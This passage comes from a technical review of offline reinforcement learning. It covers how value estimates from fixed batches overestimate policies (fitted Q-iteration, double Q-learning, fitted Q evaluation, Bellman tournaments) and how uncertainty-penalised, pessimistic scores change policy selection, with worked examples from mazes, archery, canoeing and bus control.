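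When a single policy must be chosen without any trials, the one with the highest mean value is the right choice, provided that the mean correctly represents what the data show, because the choice affects expected regret only through the selected policy's expected value. The estimates in the archery experiments did not represent the data correctly. With α = 0.01 and 25 states, a single recorded shot that hit gives an estimated reward of about 0.81 per shot, assuming that unrecorded transitions earn nothing, but no edge square has a true chance of a hit above 0.28. A prior that allowed for lucky shots would have lowered the estimate much further.

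In the tests on the bandit and the Reacher robot arm, ranking policies by a lower bound on their value almost always did worse than ranking them by the mean, but in archery a score that lowered uncertain estimates did better. The two sets of experiments used different problems as well as different data. The bandit and Reacher tests do not seem to involve a rarely visited region with misleading rewards, so there was less overestimation for a lower score to correct.

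With larger problems and neural networks, it can be difficult to choose policies better than random selection does. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) compared ways of choosing which trained policies to test live, including methods based on value estimates, and found random selection to be a "competitive baseline".

Scholl and colleagues work on a narrower question than ranking, namely whether a new policy is at least about as good as the one that produced the data. One of the methods they review changes the old policy only where the batch has more than N records of an action in a state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value in any state is then below the old one's by no more than

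[4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)]

where V_max is the largest possible size of a value, positive or negative. For a problem with the maze's 18 states and four actions, with γ = 0.975 and δ = 0.05, N has to be about 260,000 before this limit falls below 2V_max, the largest difference possible between any two policies. Their own experiments likewise showed that such guarantees need huge amounts of data to be useful in practice.

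## Value functions learned by neural networks

In problems with continuous states, such as gas turbine control, a neural network can replace the table of counts. The network predicts a value for any state and action, including pairs that never appear in the batch. Learning these predictions by repeated regression adds new ways to overestimate values.

### Fitted Q-iteration step by step

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel introduced fitted Q-iteration in 2003 as a way to learn a policy from a fixed batch. Hans describes these steps:

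1. Each recorded pair of state and action becomes an input, and the recorded reward becomes its first target.
2. A regression method learns to predict the targets from the inputs. Its predictions are the current Q-function.
3. Each target changes to r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the recorded next state, according to the current Q-function.
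4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until some stopping rule applies. The final policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The maximum in step 3 causes overestimation for the same reason that picking the policy with the highest estimate does, but it applies to every recorded transition in every round. If three actions have the same true value everywhere and the network's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the three predictions is 0.085 too high on average.

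The next regression is fitted to these inflated targets as if they were correct, and taking the maximum again adds a further 0.085. With γ = 0.95, an average overestimation of b in one round becomes 0.95 × (b + 0.085) in the next. The overestimation is 0.08 after one round, 0.65 after ten and 1.48 after fifty, and it levels off at 1.61. By then, prediction errors of about 0.1 have raised every value by sixteen times that amount. These figures assume fresh errors in each round, which is roughly what happens if the network starts from new random weights each time. Thrun and Schwartz reported the effect in 1993, and Gaskett later called it the "rising Q problem".

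Actions absent from the batch make the overestimation worse. The maximum covers every action available in the next state, including those never taken there. Suppose an operator has only used fuel settings between 0 and 0.3, and the reward rose in a straight line from 0 to 0.3 over that range. A network that continues the line predicts a reward of 1.0 at a setting of 1.0, where the real turbine might shut down. The maximum selects this prediction, and the inflated value then enters the targets of all the transitions that lead to that state. A controller learning on the real plant would try the setting and observe the actual reward, but a fixed batch gains no new records.

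Hans saw values rise in this way on a pole-balancing problem, in which the controller pushes left, pushes right or does nothing, and has to keep a pole upright for 3,000 steps. A network with unbounded outputs soon predicted values above the highest reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the most any value could plausibly be. Only 23 of its 50 policies kept the pole up. When Hans limited the outputs to at most 5% above the largest target, 37 of 50 policies succeeded. The limit mainly slows the rise, because it increases with the targets. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.95, no policy is worth more than 20, but the targets could still reach 400.

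Hans trained 50 networks on each of three batches, and each batch produced both good and poor policies, because the initial weights and the order of the training examples are random. Even with about 60,000 observations, an occasional round produced a policy that dropped the pole. So a user of this method will usually have several candidate policies from the same batch and will need a way to choose among them.

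### Van Hasselt's double estimator

In 2010 van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning to reduce the overestimation caused by taking the maximum over estimated action values. The method keeps two separate estimates of the Q-function and uses one to choose the action that looks best in the next state and the other to estimate that action's value.

If the two estimates have independent errors, the second does not tend to be too high for the action the first selected. The average error is zero when the actions are equally good. When they differ in value, the first estimate sometimes selects a worse one, so the result is slightly too low on average.

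Van Hasselt argued that double Q-learning uses data as efficiently as ordinary Q-learning, because the final policy can combine both estimates. In 2014, Hans considered it unclear whether this also holds when a neural network replaces the table. Double Q-learning does not correct errors that the two estimates share. If both are learned from a batch in which nobody fell into the trap, both will overrate the step beside it.

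### Fitted policy evaluation

Fitted policy evaluation, also known as fitted Q evaluation, follows the same steps but keeps the policy fixed. Its target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the policy would take. In the example with three equally good actions, prediction errors that average zero would then leave the value estimate unbiased, provided the policy was not chosen because of those same errors.

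The method still needs a value for π(s′), but the batch may not include that action in s′. Suppose the batch contains a move from state 1 to state 2 with no reward. The only action recorded in state 2 earns 1 and ends the run, but the policy being evaluated takes a different one. With γ = 0.9, a network that predicts 10 for the unrecorded action will give state 1 a value of 9, and one that predicts −10 will give it −9, even though both fit the recorded transitions perfectly.

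This is common with policies from fitted Q-iteration, which take the actions with the highest predicted values. Some of those predictions were high only because the batch contained no data that would have lowered them.

### How well the estimates matched true performance

Hans trained groups of policies on the same batch with identical settings and measured how each policy actually performed. He then correlated these results with each policy's estimated value, averaged over the starting states in the batch. The test problems were pole-balancing and a continuous version of the canoeing problem, with 500 recorded steps. For pole-balancing, he added a bonus for keeping the pole nearly vertical, so that policies that never dropped it could still earn different rewards.

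| Source of the value estimate | Pole, 50 episodes | Pole, 100 episodes | Canoeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own Q-function from learning | −0.02 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Separate evaluation, neural network | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Separate evaluation, neural network, new data | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Separate evaluation, regression trees | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Separate evaluation, regression trees, new data | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

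The Q-function that produced a policy was almost useless for judging it. Evaluating the policy separately helped, even with the same kind of network and the same data. Hans attributes this to two differences: separate evaluation doesn't take a maximum over actions, and the policy stays fixed between rounds. Learning the values of one fixed policy is also easier than learning a policy and its values together.

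If estimates and true performances follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation is also the share of the possible improvement that a user gets by picking the highest estimate. A correlation of 0.46 then captures a little under half of what perfect selection would gain over a random pick, and 0.17 captures about a sixth. The policies that actually ranked first show the same general pattern:

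| Policy selected | Pole, 50 episodes | Pole, 100 episodes | Canoeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.222 | 0.220 | 12.9 |
| Highest by neural network evaluation | 0.255 | 0.273 | 13.1 |
| Highest by regression trees | 0.273 | 0.294 | 14.1 |

The figures are average rewards per step. With 50 episodes, the trees selected better policies than the network despite a slightly lower correlation, so the correlation is only a rough guide to the quality of the top choice. (Hans's commentary says that the network had the higher correlation with 100 episodes, which contradicts his own tables.)

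### Why regression trees judged the networks better

Hans used extremely randomized trees, which repeatedly split the recorded data at random points and predict the average target within each final group. A neural network instead fits one smooth function to all the data, so the two methods tend to make errors in different places.

A policy from fitted Q-iteration takes actions that its network overrated. A second network trained on the same data will probably overrate many of the same actions. Suppose the errors of two estimators have equal spread and a correlation of 0.9. When the first overrates an action by 2, the second overrates it by 1.8 on average. With a correlation of 0.3, the second overrates it by only 0.6. The second estimator can therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate overall, as long as its errors are less correlated with the first's.

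Hans mentions, without giving figures, that the correlation with true performance was lower when trees evaluated policies that trees had also produced. This supports the explanation above, so the advantage probably comes more from the mismatch between the two methods than from any general superiority of trees.

A tree's prediction is an average of recorded targets, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and its values can't climb past the highest plausible value as a network's can. But trees need a reasonable amount of data. With 50 episodes of pole-balancing, about 300 observations, their correlation was no better than the network's. Changing the estimator also can't make up for events missing from the batch.

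### A larger test with 256 policies per task

In Hans's experiments, the policies in each group differed only by chance. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Paine and colleagues at DeepMind, compared policies trained with different hyperparameters, which are settings a user chooses before training, such as the size of the network. It covered ten simulated tasks, including moving blocks with a robot arm and using camera images to steer a humanoid body with 56 controllable joints.

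For each task, Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies with three algorithms:

- **Behaviour cloning** (64 policies) imitates the recorded actions.
- **Critic-regularized regression**, or CRR (128 policies), also imitates them but gives more weight to actions with high estimated values.
- **D4PG** (64 policies) takes whatever action has the highest estimated value, however far it is from the recorded ones.

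All three algorithms learn their value functions with the same update, so differences in overestimation come from how each chooses its policy. The study scored each policy by its estimated value in the starting states, first with the value function from training and then with a new one learned by fitted Q evaluation on the same data. It measured the true values by running each policy for 100 episodes.

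The value functions learned during training overestimated the policies' values on every task. D4PG had the largest overestimates, followed by CRR and then behaviour cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest estimates but were actually the worst, so a user who compared all three algorithms by these estimates would have chosen a D4PG policy.

Fitted Q evaluation substantially reduced the overestimation but still greatly overestimated the value of D4PG's humanoid policies. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning and CRR. It stayed low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, and also for all three algorithms combined.

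Better policies also tended to be less overrated, as in the earlier canoeing experiments. With the humanoid, this effect was apparently strong enough to reverse the policies' ranking.

Regret was also low, assuming that the user could run the five highest-ranked policies and keep the best. For behaviour cloning and CRR, it was often close to zero and usually much lower than the median policy's. But the median is easy to beat with five trials, since the best of five random picks beats it 97% of the time. The rank correlations are stronger evidence because they do not depend on live trials.

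Paine and colleagues reasonably concluded that offline selection is feasible, provided that the candidate policies stay close to the recorded behaviour and are ranked by fitted Q evaluation. They did not examine how much data reliable selection requires or how the source of the data affects it. Unlike Tang and Wiens, they used the same data for learning and for ranking.

### A shared benchmark and the current leaders

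*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a shared set of tests for comparing evaluation methods on the same policies and data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes two groups of tasks in DOPE, each with its own datasets and policies. The policies include snapshots saved at exponentially increasing intervals, so they cover both early and late stages of training. The benchmark measures the error in the estimated values, rank correlation and regret at k.

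*Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses a strict version of the regret measure on DOPE. It counts only the policy ranked first and divides its regret by the difference between the best and worst true values. A score of 0.1 means that this policy's true value is below the best by a tenth of that difference.

The paper names energy-based transition models, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, as the best method on the benchmark, well ahead of earlier ones. It lists fitted Q evaluation among the classic methods. The newer method learns a model of the transitions and evaluates policies in that model. This is the same approach as the estimated models described at the start, but with far more powerful networks. A learned model can be more accurate across a benchmark and still lack a hazard that is missing from its training data. The benchmark's measures would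 not show this separately because they average over many policies.

Published results for learning algorithms provide less information about policy selection than one might expect. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most papers on offline learning avoid the selection problem by reporting results for the best hyperparameters. Finding those hyperparameters usually requires running the policies, which a user with only a batch of data can't do.

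Fitted Q evaluation has hyperparameters too, as Miyaguchi points out in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022). Paine and colleagues found its rankings fairly stable when they varied the number of training steps, but for D4PG on one task the ranking eventually deteriorated. They left how to choose the other hyperparameters as an open problem.

### A bus route where the critic's own values worked

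A recent study of bus control, *From Observation to Intervention* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), supports using the value function from training, despite Hans's results. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch together, and holding some of them briefly at stops restores the gaps. Shen, Bi and colleagues learned holding policies from records in which nobody had held any buses, by treating an unusually slow trip between two stops as if it were a deliberate hold.

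One study trained policies with different hyperparameters on 50 morning peaks from a simulator of a 43-stop route in Chengdu, with travel times drawn from real GPS data. It scored each policy by the average value its critic (the network that estimates values) gave at the end of training, then ran the policy for 100 simulated mornings to measure its true return. The rank correlation between score and true return was 0.67, with a reported p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

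The critics also underestimated the returns. Shen and colleagues attribute this to low rewards in the records, most of which come from poorly running service. A network that learns from a batch therefore does not always overestimate.

The correlation of 0.67 is good evidence that the critic's value can identify failed training runs, but much weaker evidence that it can find the best of the successful ones. The policies fell into two separate clusters, one good and one in which training had failed. A score that separates two such groups perfectly but orders the policies within each group at random has an expected rank correlation of 3q(1 − q), where q is the share of failures. That gives 0.75 if half the policies fail and 0.67 if a third do.

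One of the five highest-ranked policies was very good. It kept the standard deviation of the gaps between buses to 98 seconds with an average hold of 28 seconds, while the best policy of all achieved 96 seconds with the same average hold. Finding it among the five would still take live trials. The other four had standard deviations from 111 to 125 seconds, and three of them had shorter holds.

Selection was probably easier in this study than in Hans's experiments, for two reasons. Hans's candidates all had the same settings, so the differences between them were harder to predict. The bus records also had unusually broad coverage, because traffic delays occur however the buses are spaced, which made the derived holds more varied than those of a controller following a rule. When Shen and colleagues instead trained policies on records from a rule-based controller, the policies performed worse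 than the controller, and the group suggests narrower coverage as the reason.

### Why a low Bellman error does not certify a value estimate

A true value function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so it seems natural to check an estimate by how closely it does so. The Bellman error of a Q-function in a given state and action is the difference between its value there and the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. Nobody can calculate that expectation from a single recorded transition. What one can calculate is the temporal-difference error, which uses the recorded reward and next state instead:

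Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, π(s′))

The temporal-difference error, averaged over many records of the same state and action, is the Bellman error. But as van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, the mean squared temporal-difference error equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). This variance depends on the Q-function under test, so minimising the mean squared temporal-difference error favours functions that give similar values to all possible next states, whether or not those values are right.

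The policy from the earlier example, which earns 1 per step until a catastrophe with a 0.1 chance per step, shows how badly this can mislead. Its true value is 6.90 at γ = 0.95. The next table gives the mean squared temporal-difference error of three candidate values in two batches of ten records:

| Candidate value | No catastrophe in the batch | One catastrophe in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36.1 |
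| 6.90 (true) | 0.43 | 3.86 |
| 1.42 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

In both cases, the true value scores worse than a wrong one. In the batch without a catastrophe, the inflated value of 20 fits perfectly. In the other batch, where the recorded rate of catastrophes is exactly right, the true value has no Bellman error, and its score of 3.86 is entirely variance. The much lower value of 1.42 scores better because it makes survival and catastrophe look nearly alike.

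Even if the Bellman error could be measured exactly, it would have two problems as a check on value estimates. First, small errors add up. The error in a policy's value is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the path the policy follows, so at γ = 0.95, a Bellman error of 0.05 in every state produces an error of 1 in value. Second, the check covers only the states and actions in the batch, and the policy's path may include others. In the two-state example, the estimates of 9 and −9 both had zero Bellman error on every recorded transition.

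The temporal-difference error can also mislead when used to rank policies, because the returns of a policy that reliably earns nothing are easy to predict, so its error can be zero. Paine and colleagues found that the average temporal-difference error ranked policies poorly. They suggest that it reflects the quality of the value function more than the quality of the policy.

Bellman tournaments address the variance problem. They choose among several estimated Q-functions for one policy, which helps to set up an evaluation method but does not itself rank policies. For each pair of candidates i and j, the method calculates the average of

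(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) × (temporal-difference error of Qᵢ)

on records held out from training. It takes the absolute value, subtracts a penalty that depends on the difference between the two candidates, and keeps each candidate's worst result against any rival. The candidate with the smallest worst result wins. Because the temporal-difference error is not squared, its random part averages out.

In the batch with one catastrophe, the true value of 6.90 has an average error of zero and scores zero when compared with 1.42, before any penalty. The value of 1.42 scores 4.35 when compared with 6.90, so the tournament selects the true value. In the batch with no catastrophe, the same calculation gives 0 for the value of 20 and about 8.6 for 6.90, so the tournament again selects the inflated estimate.

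In experiments on Hopper, a simulated robot, van der Laan and colleagues often found the method more accurate than an earlier tournament. The two performed about equally well on the Deep OPE benchmark. Their theory assumes that the batch covers every state and action the policy would reach. They also show that a version of the earlier tournament that rescales the candidates by their spread in the validation data can perform poorly when the candidates differ mainly in rare states missing from that data.

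### Overestimation in general or a preference for danger

These experiments recorded returns and rankings, but none measured how close the selected policies came to failure. A policy with a low return may have failed for reasons unrelated to a nearby hazard.

Pole-balancing is a poor test of whether missing catastrophes cause overestimation, because its batches contain many falls. When actions are chosen at random, the pole falls after about six steps, so roughly one observation in six ends in a fall. The network still overestimated values, which must have come from taking the maximum over estimated action values and from the network's own errors.

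The canoeing problem has a hazard beside the highest rewards. In the version with discrete states, ranking policies by estimated value did worse than picking one at random. With networks, the correlation was −0.03, so the estimates contained almost no information about which policies were better, but they did not clearly favour worse ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but one possible reason for the different results is that a table learns about each position separately, while a network that has learned from a fall at one position also lowers its predictions for nearby positions. That could partly make up for falls missing from the data, though it could also make the network too pessimistic about a safe spot next to a dangerous one.

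The humanoid results come closest to showing a preference for bad policies, since the worst policies had the highest value estimates. But those policies differed from the others because they were trained with D4PG, which does not keep its policies near the recorded actions. In a plant whose operators avoid danger, unfamiliar actions are often dangerous, so a preference for unfamiliar actions would also favor dangerous ones. In a simulated body, an unfamiliar movement may simply be useless. To separate a preference for unfamiliar actions from a preference for dangerous ones, an experiment would have to compare policies that depart equally far from the data and record how often each comes within one mistake of disaster.

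## Lowering estimates in proportion to their uncertainty

A cautious analyst can subtract a penalty from each policy's estimated value, making it larger where the estimate is less certain, and rank the policies by what remains. Hans does this with the quantile value function:

V_u(s) = V(s) − ξσ(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value in state s, and σ(s) is the standard deviation due to estimating the model from limited data. ξ sets how cautious the score is, and at ξ = 0 the score is the plain estimate. If the possible true values follow a normal distribution, the true value exceeds the score with probability 84% at ξ = 1, 97.7% at ξ = 2 and 99.9% at ξ = 3.

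In one of Hans's illustrations, two actions have expected values of 5 and 4.5, but the first is much less certain. With ξ = 1 their scores are 3.3 and 3.6, so the second action ranks higher, as it does for any ξ above about 0.6.

To score a whole policy, Hans averages V_u over all states. This is usually a little more cautious than applying ξ to the standard deviation of the average, because the average of several standard deviations is at least as large. Unlike shrinkage towards a common value, the penalty never raises a low estimate.

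### Calculating the standard deviation

The most direct way to estimate σ is to sample many complete models, for example 1,000, from a Dirichlet posterior, which describes the transition probabilities that are plausible given the batch. Evaluating the same policy in every model gives a set of values whose spread approximates σ. If the policy changed between models, the spread would mix the values of different policies.

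Hans applied this to his three-state gambling problem, where staying put is the best choice but the thirteen recorded observations make gambling look attractive. Leaving to gamble has a value of 2.65 in the average model, but its mean value across 1,000 sampled models is 1.23, with a standard deviation of 5.71. The difference between the two values is the nonlinearity bias, which sampling avoids. A planner using ξ = 1 stays put, a choice whose value has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.56.

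Sampling is slow because every model needs its own evaluation. Schneegass and colleagues instead calculate σ directly by uncertainty propagation, the standard way to work out how measurement errors affect a result. If a small change in an input x changes the output f by D times as much, an error in x produces an error about D times as large in f. For many inputs and outputs this becomes

Cov(f) = D Cov(x) Dᵀ

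where D holds all the partial derivatives and the covariance matrices hold the variances and covariances. The method starts with the covariances of the estimated probabilities and rewards, and applies this rule each time it applies the Bellman equation, until both the values and their covariances settle.

The full matrix takes a great deal of memory, which grows with the fifth power of the number of states. Hans could not use it for a canoeing problem with 400 states. Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, presented a cheaper version that keeps only the variances. For a fixed policy, each round updates

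σ²Q(s, a) ← Σ [γP̂]² σ²V(s′) + Σ [R̂ + γV(s′)]² σ²P̂ + Σ P̂² σ²R̂

with all sums over the next state s′. The first sum carries over uncertainty about later states, the second adds uncertainty about where the action leads, and the third adds uncertainty about the reward. This takes about as much computation as the ordinary Bellman update. In a test with six states, 5,000 updates took 14 seconds instead of seven minutes.

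Leaving out the covariances can make σ too large or too small. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and the estimated probability of each has a standard deviation of 0.1. If both states are worth 10, which one follows doesn't matter, so the uncertainty in the probabilities should add no uncertainty to the value. The calculation without covariances gives 1.4 before discounting. If the states are worth 10 and −10, the correct figure is 2, but that calculation still gives 1.4.

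Hans saw the effect when he used σ as a bonus to encourage exploration. In the six-state test, the version that needs less computation collected a total reward of 0.62 million, compared with 2.59 million for the full matrix. He attributes the difference to underestimated uncertainty. In the maze with the trap, the two versions did about equally well.

### Why it corrected the archery and canoeing rankings

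In Hans's archery experiments, the quantile score with ξ = 3 selected policies earning 0.48 per step. It did about equally well with 300 and 500 observations. With 2,000, it rose with true performance, unlike the plain estimates. It also corrected the ranking of policies in canoeing.

Lucky hits lose their influence because an estimate from few shots has a large standard deviation, which lowers its score. With a uniform prior on the chance of a hit, one hit from one shot at an edge square gives an estimate of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24. Ten hits in twenty shots from the centre give an estimate of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The edge square has the higher estimate, but with ξ = 3 its score is −0.04 and the centre's is 0.19.

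Further shots from the edge soon include misses, because the true chance of a hit there is low. A misleading record in archery is therefore nearly always short, and short records get large penalties. The same is true beside the waterfall, where the chance of taking ten steps one unit from the edge without falling is less than 3%.

The penalty can also improve average performance when a planner uses it to find a policy. Hans generated 10,000 policies for a two-dimensional version of the river, each from 40,000 observations. Setting ξ to 0.5 reduced the number of poor policies and raised average performance. Setting it to 1 reduced the number of poor policies further, but average performance was lower. When data were scarce, a high ξ made the policies worse because the planner chose actions mainly for their low uncertainty.

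### Why it failed in the maze

The quantile score with ξ = 3 selected good policies for the maze at 300 and 500 observations. At 1,000 and 2,000, it tended to select poor ones, though less consistently than the plain estimate did. Hans suggests a higher ξ would help but warns that the uncertainty could then dominate the score in smaller batches.

It seems odd that a cautious score gets worse with more data. One possible explanation, which Hans does not give, is that as the batch grows, the penalty for a hazard missing from it shrinks too quickly.

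With plain counting there is no penalty at all, because a clean record has a calculated variance of zero. The simplified short route past the trap then keeps its full estimate of 0.904, however high ξ is. (Its true value is 0.761, and the safe detour is worth 0.817.)

With the prior that Hans used, α = 0.01 for each of the 18 states, the estimated risk p̂ and its variance after n clean visits to the step beside the trap are

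p̂ = 0.01 / (n + 0.18)

Var(p̂) = p̂(1 − p̂) / (n + 1.18)

(The variance formula printed in the thesis has a 1 where the total count belongs, which would make some variances negative.) A fall lowers the short route's value by 2.850, so the route's score at ξ = 3 is 0.904 − 2.850 × (p̂ + 3 × the standard deviation of p̂).

After five clean visits the score is 0.747, below the detour's 0.817, so the analyst correctly takes the detour. The score rises to 0.821 after ten clean visits and 0.861 after twenty, so the analyst wrongly stops taking the detour, even though the true risk is still 5%.

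The next table applies the calculation to Hans's four batch sizes, assuming that each of the 72 state-action pairs has the same number of observations. The last column gives the route's score using the exact 95% upper bound on the risk, which the rule of three approximates.

| Observations | Visits per pair | Chance of no fall | Score at ξ = 3 | ξ needed to reject the short route | Score from the 95% bound |
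|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 | 81% | 0.71 | 1.3 | −0.60 |
| 500 | 7 | 70% | 0.79 | 2.2 | −0.09 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 49% | 0.84 | 4.4 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 28 | 24% | 0.87 | 8.7 | 0.61 |

The score passes the detour's 0.817 between 500 and 1,000 observations, the same range in which Hans's ranking began to fail. A larger batch is less likely to contain no falls, but Hans ranked 25 policies, each from a separate batch. Even with 28 visits per batch, at least one of the 25 almost certainly contains no falls, and a policy from such a batch gets a high score.

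The small prior causes this problem. For a clean record, the standard deviation of the risk is roughly √α/n, or 0.1/n when α = 0.01. Three standard deviations are then only 0.3/n, whereas by the rule of three a clean record is compatible with a risk of up to 3/n. To match that bound, the analyst would need a ξ of about 30, which would make almost any other estimate useless. In the archery example, it would lower the centre's estimated 0.50 chance of a hit by about 3, to well below zero.

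This prior makes the analyst nearly certain that there is no danger. After ten clean visits, the probability that the risk exceeds the break-even level of 3.1% is only about 1%, compared with 71% under a uniform prior.

A larger α would probably help more than a larger ξ. Hans generally prefers α = m/|S|, which is 3/18 here, or about 0.17, because a move in the maze has up to three outcomes. With that prior, selecting by the score at ξ = 3 would rule out the short route until about 43 clean visits.

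These figures assume that the other unseen next states are harmless. If those states instead earn nothing, or if the analyst uses the formula for σ that takes less computation, the short route passes at 18 or 19 visits, so the failure should begin between 1,000 and 2,000 observations. The figures also assume that the analyst knows the penalty for a fall. Hans does not say in his description what reward he assigned to transitions that never occurred. If it was zero, the short route would pass even at four visits.

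More importantly, the calculation assumes that the detour's value is known. Hans's prior allows for the possibility that any step might lead to the trap, even steps that in fact cannot. With four visits to every step of both routes, the penalty applies to four steps on the short route and eight on the detour, giving scores of 0.51 and 0.27. When the steps are visited equally often, the short route scores higher at every batch size. The explanation therefore fits only if the batch contains many more records of the detour, and Hans does not report how often each step was visited. The quantile score may have succeeded in small batches for a different reason, such as penalising policies that relied on untried actions.

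Using the 95% bound, the analyst rejects the short route at all four batch sizes. If the short route really is too dangerous, the analyst chooses it in at most 5% of batches, whatever the batch size. But the analyst can also reject the route when it is safe enough to take. With no risk at all, the analyst still takes the detour until there are 97 clean visits, losing 0.087 per run. If the true risk is 2%, the short route is better by 0.030, but after 100 visits the analyst chooses it only 13% of the time. The analyst also has to know which steps might lead to a catastrophe. Applying the bound equally to every step penalises a longer route more, as the quantile score does.

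### What a lower confidence bound guarantees

Researchers call the general approach pessimism. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain it with an inequality that applies to any choice based on estimates. Let s be the selected policy and b the best one. For any policy i,

v_b − vₛ ≤ (v_b − vᵢ) + (vᵢ − v̂ᵢ) + maxⱼ (v̂ⱼ − vⱼ)

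The inequality holds because the selected policy's estimate is at least as high as policy i's. The left side is the regret. The right side is the sum of how far policy i falls short of the best policy, how far policy i's estimate falls below its true value, and the largest overestimate of any policy.

The limit on regret is small if at least one good policy is not badly underestimated and no policy is badly overestimated. With thousands of policies to choose from, the second condition is much harder to meet than the first. In the earlier table of three policies, overestimating policy C by 2 led to a regret of 1.5, whereas underestimating it by 2 would have done no harm.

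Suppose the analyst has a margin uᵢ for each policy and can be 95% confident that every estimate is within its margin of the true value. Choosing the highest v̂ᵢ then gives a regret of at most u_b plus the largest margin of any policy. Choosing the highest lower bound, v̂ᵢ − uᵢ, removes the overestimates, and the regret is at most

(v_b − vᵢ) + 2uᵢ, for whichever policy i makes this smallest

If the best policy has a margin of 0.5 and some untested policy has a margin of 10, the limit is 10.5 for the plain estimates and 1 for the lower bounds.

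The margins must hold for all the candidates at once, so they need to be wider than for a single policy. For 25 candidates with normal errors, about 3.1 standard deviations are enough for 95% confidence. Hans's ξ = 3 would have been a reasonable choice for his 25 policies if σ had been right.

Buckman and colleagues also argue that choosing policies by plain estimates will usually perform close to its worst case. They say that in most real problems, bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data provide little information about most of them, so a policy with a large overestimate is probably bad. This argument is good for learning, where the search covers every possible policy, but weaker when an analyst compares five finished controllers that have each passed other checks.

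### Coverage of one good policy

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, a 2025 review, compares how much data is needed to choose policies by plain estimates and by pessimistic ones. If the batch covers every reachable state and action reasonably well, choosing the policy with the highest plain estimate already achieves the best possible worst-case rate. Pessimism has an advantage when coverage is uneven, because it needs data only on the states and actions that one optimal policy would use.

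The number of those records still matters. In the review's main bound, the loss from a given state and action is proportional to 1/√f, where f is how often they appear in the data. If the best policy depends on an action that makes up 1% of the records instead of 50%, this part of the bound is about seven times larger.

The review's penalty for a state and action with n records has two parts:

√(variance of what follows / n) + H/n

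This formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, which limits how much reward is at stake. If the data contain no catastrophes, the first part can be zero, but the second remains and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as does the rule of three's upper bound multiplied by the possible loss. An analyst worried about catastrophes missing from the data should therefore prefer this kind of penalty to one that depends only on the observed variance.

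Guaranteed penalties can be far too large for small batches. Buckman and colleagues derive one from the number of records and the largest possible value, using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its expectation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the margin for a single Bellman update is

[1 / (1 − γ)] × √[ln(2|S||A|/δ) / 2n]

and is never more than 1/(1 − γ). For a problem the size of the maze with γ = 0.975 and δ = 0.05, the margin after 28 visits is about 15, and no policy can be worth more than 40. It takes about 6,400 records of each action in each state to bring it down to 1, and the errors from successive steps then add up. A smaller penalty such as Hans's is more useful for ranking, but it loses the guarantee.

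### What caution costs

If the data cover the best policy poorly, pessimistic scoring will probably rule it out. Suppose the best policy has a margin of 10, while a well-covered policy has a margin of 0.5 and a true value 1 lower. The analyst may not find the best policy, but the guarantee still limits regret to 2, because the chosen policy's true value is at most 1 below that of the well-covered policy.

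Buckman and colleagues compared the approaches on a small grid and on four simplified Atari games, using data that ranged from nearly optimal play to random actions. The plain method did well with varied data but poorly with data from a nearly optimal player, which rarely shows what happens after a mistake. The pessimistic method used for the games imitated good players and improved somewhat on weaker ones. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, while the plain method was nearly optimal at intermediate levels of randomness.

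The method they used for the games penalises any departure from the recorded behaviour, however much evidence there is about the alternative. They call such methods proximal and show that these may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. They used one because they believed in 2020 that nobody knew how to calculate a valid uncertainty for a neural network. On the grid, where uncertainty can be calculated by counting observations, penalties based on it did better.

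Pessimism can also favour policies that choose at random between actions. If a state has two actions with two records each, the errors in their value estimates partly cancel when a policy takes each action half the time. The margin from the state-level bound of Buckman and colleagues is about 29% smaller for this policy than for one that always takes the same action. In Hans's river experiments, policies that mixed actions also performed better than those that did not.

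Even a correct penalty can lower the average result. Suppose one policy is known to be worth 10, and another has an expected value of 11 with a standard deviation of 3. With ξ = 1, the scores are 10 and 11 − 3 = 8, so the analyst chooses the first policy, which is worth 1 less on average. A penalty makes sense when the expected values may be too high, or when avoiding a very bad choice matters more than the average.

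Pessimistic model selection, described in a 2021 paper, applies lower bounds to policies already trained with deep reinforcement learning. It estimates a confidence interval for each candidate's value and selects the candidate with the highest lower limit. Its reliability depends on whether the intervals are wide enough, and a hazard missing from the data can make them too narrow.

### Weighing a gain against its statistical significance

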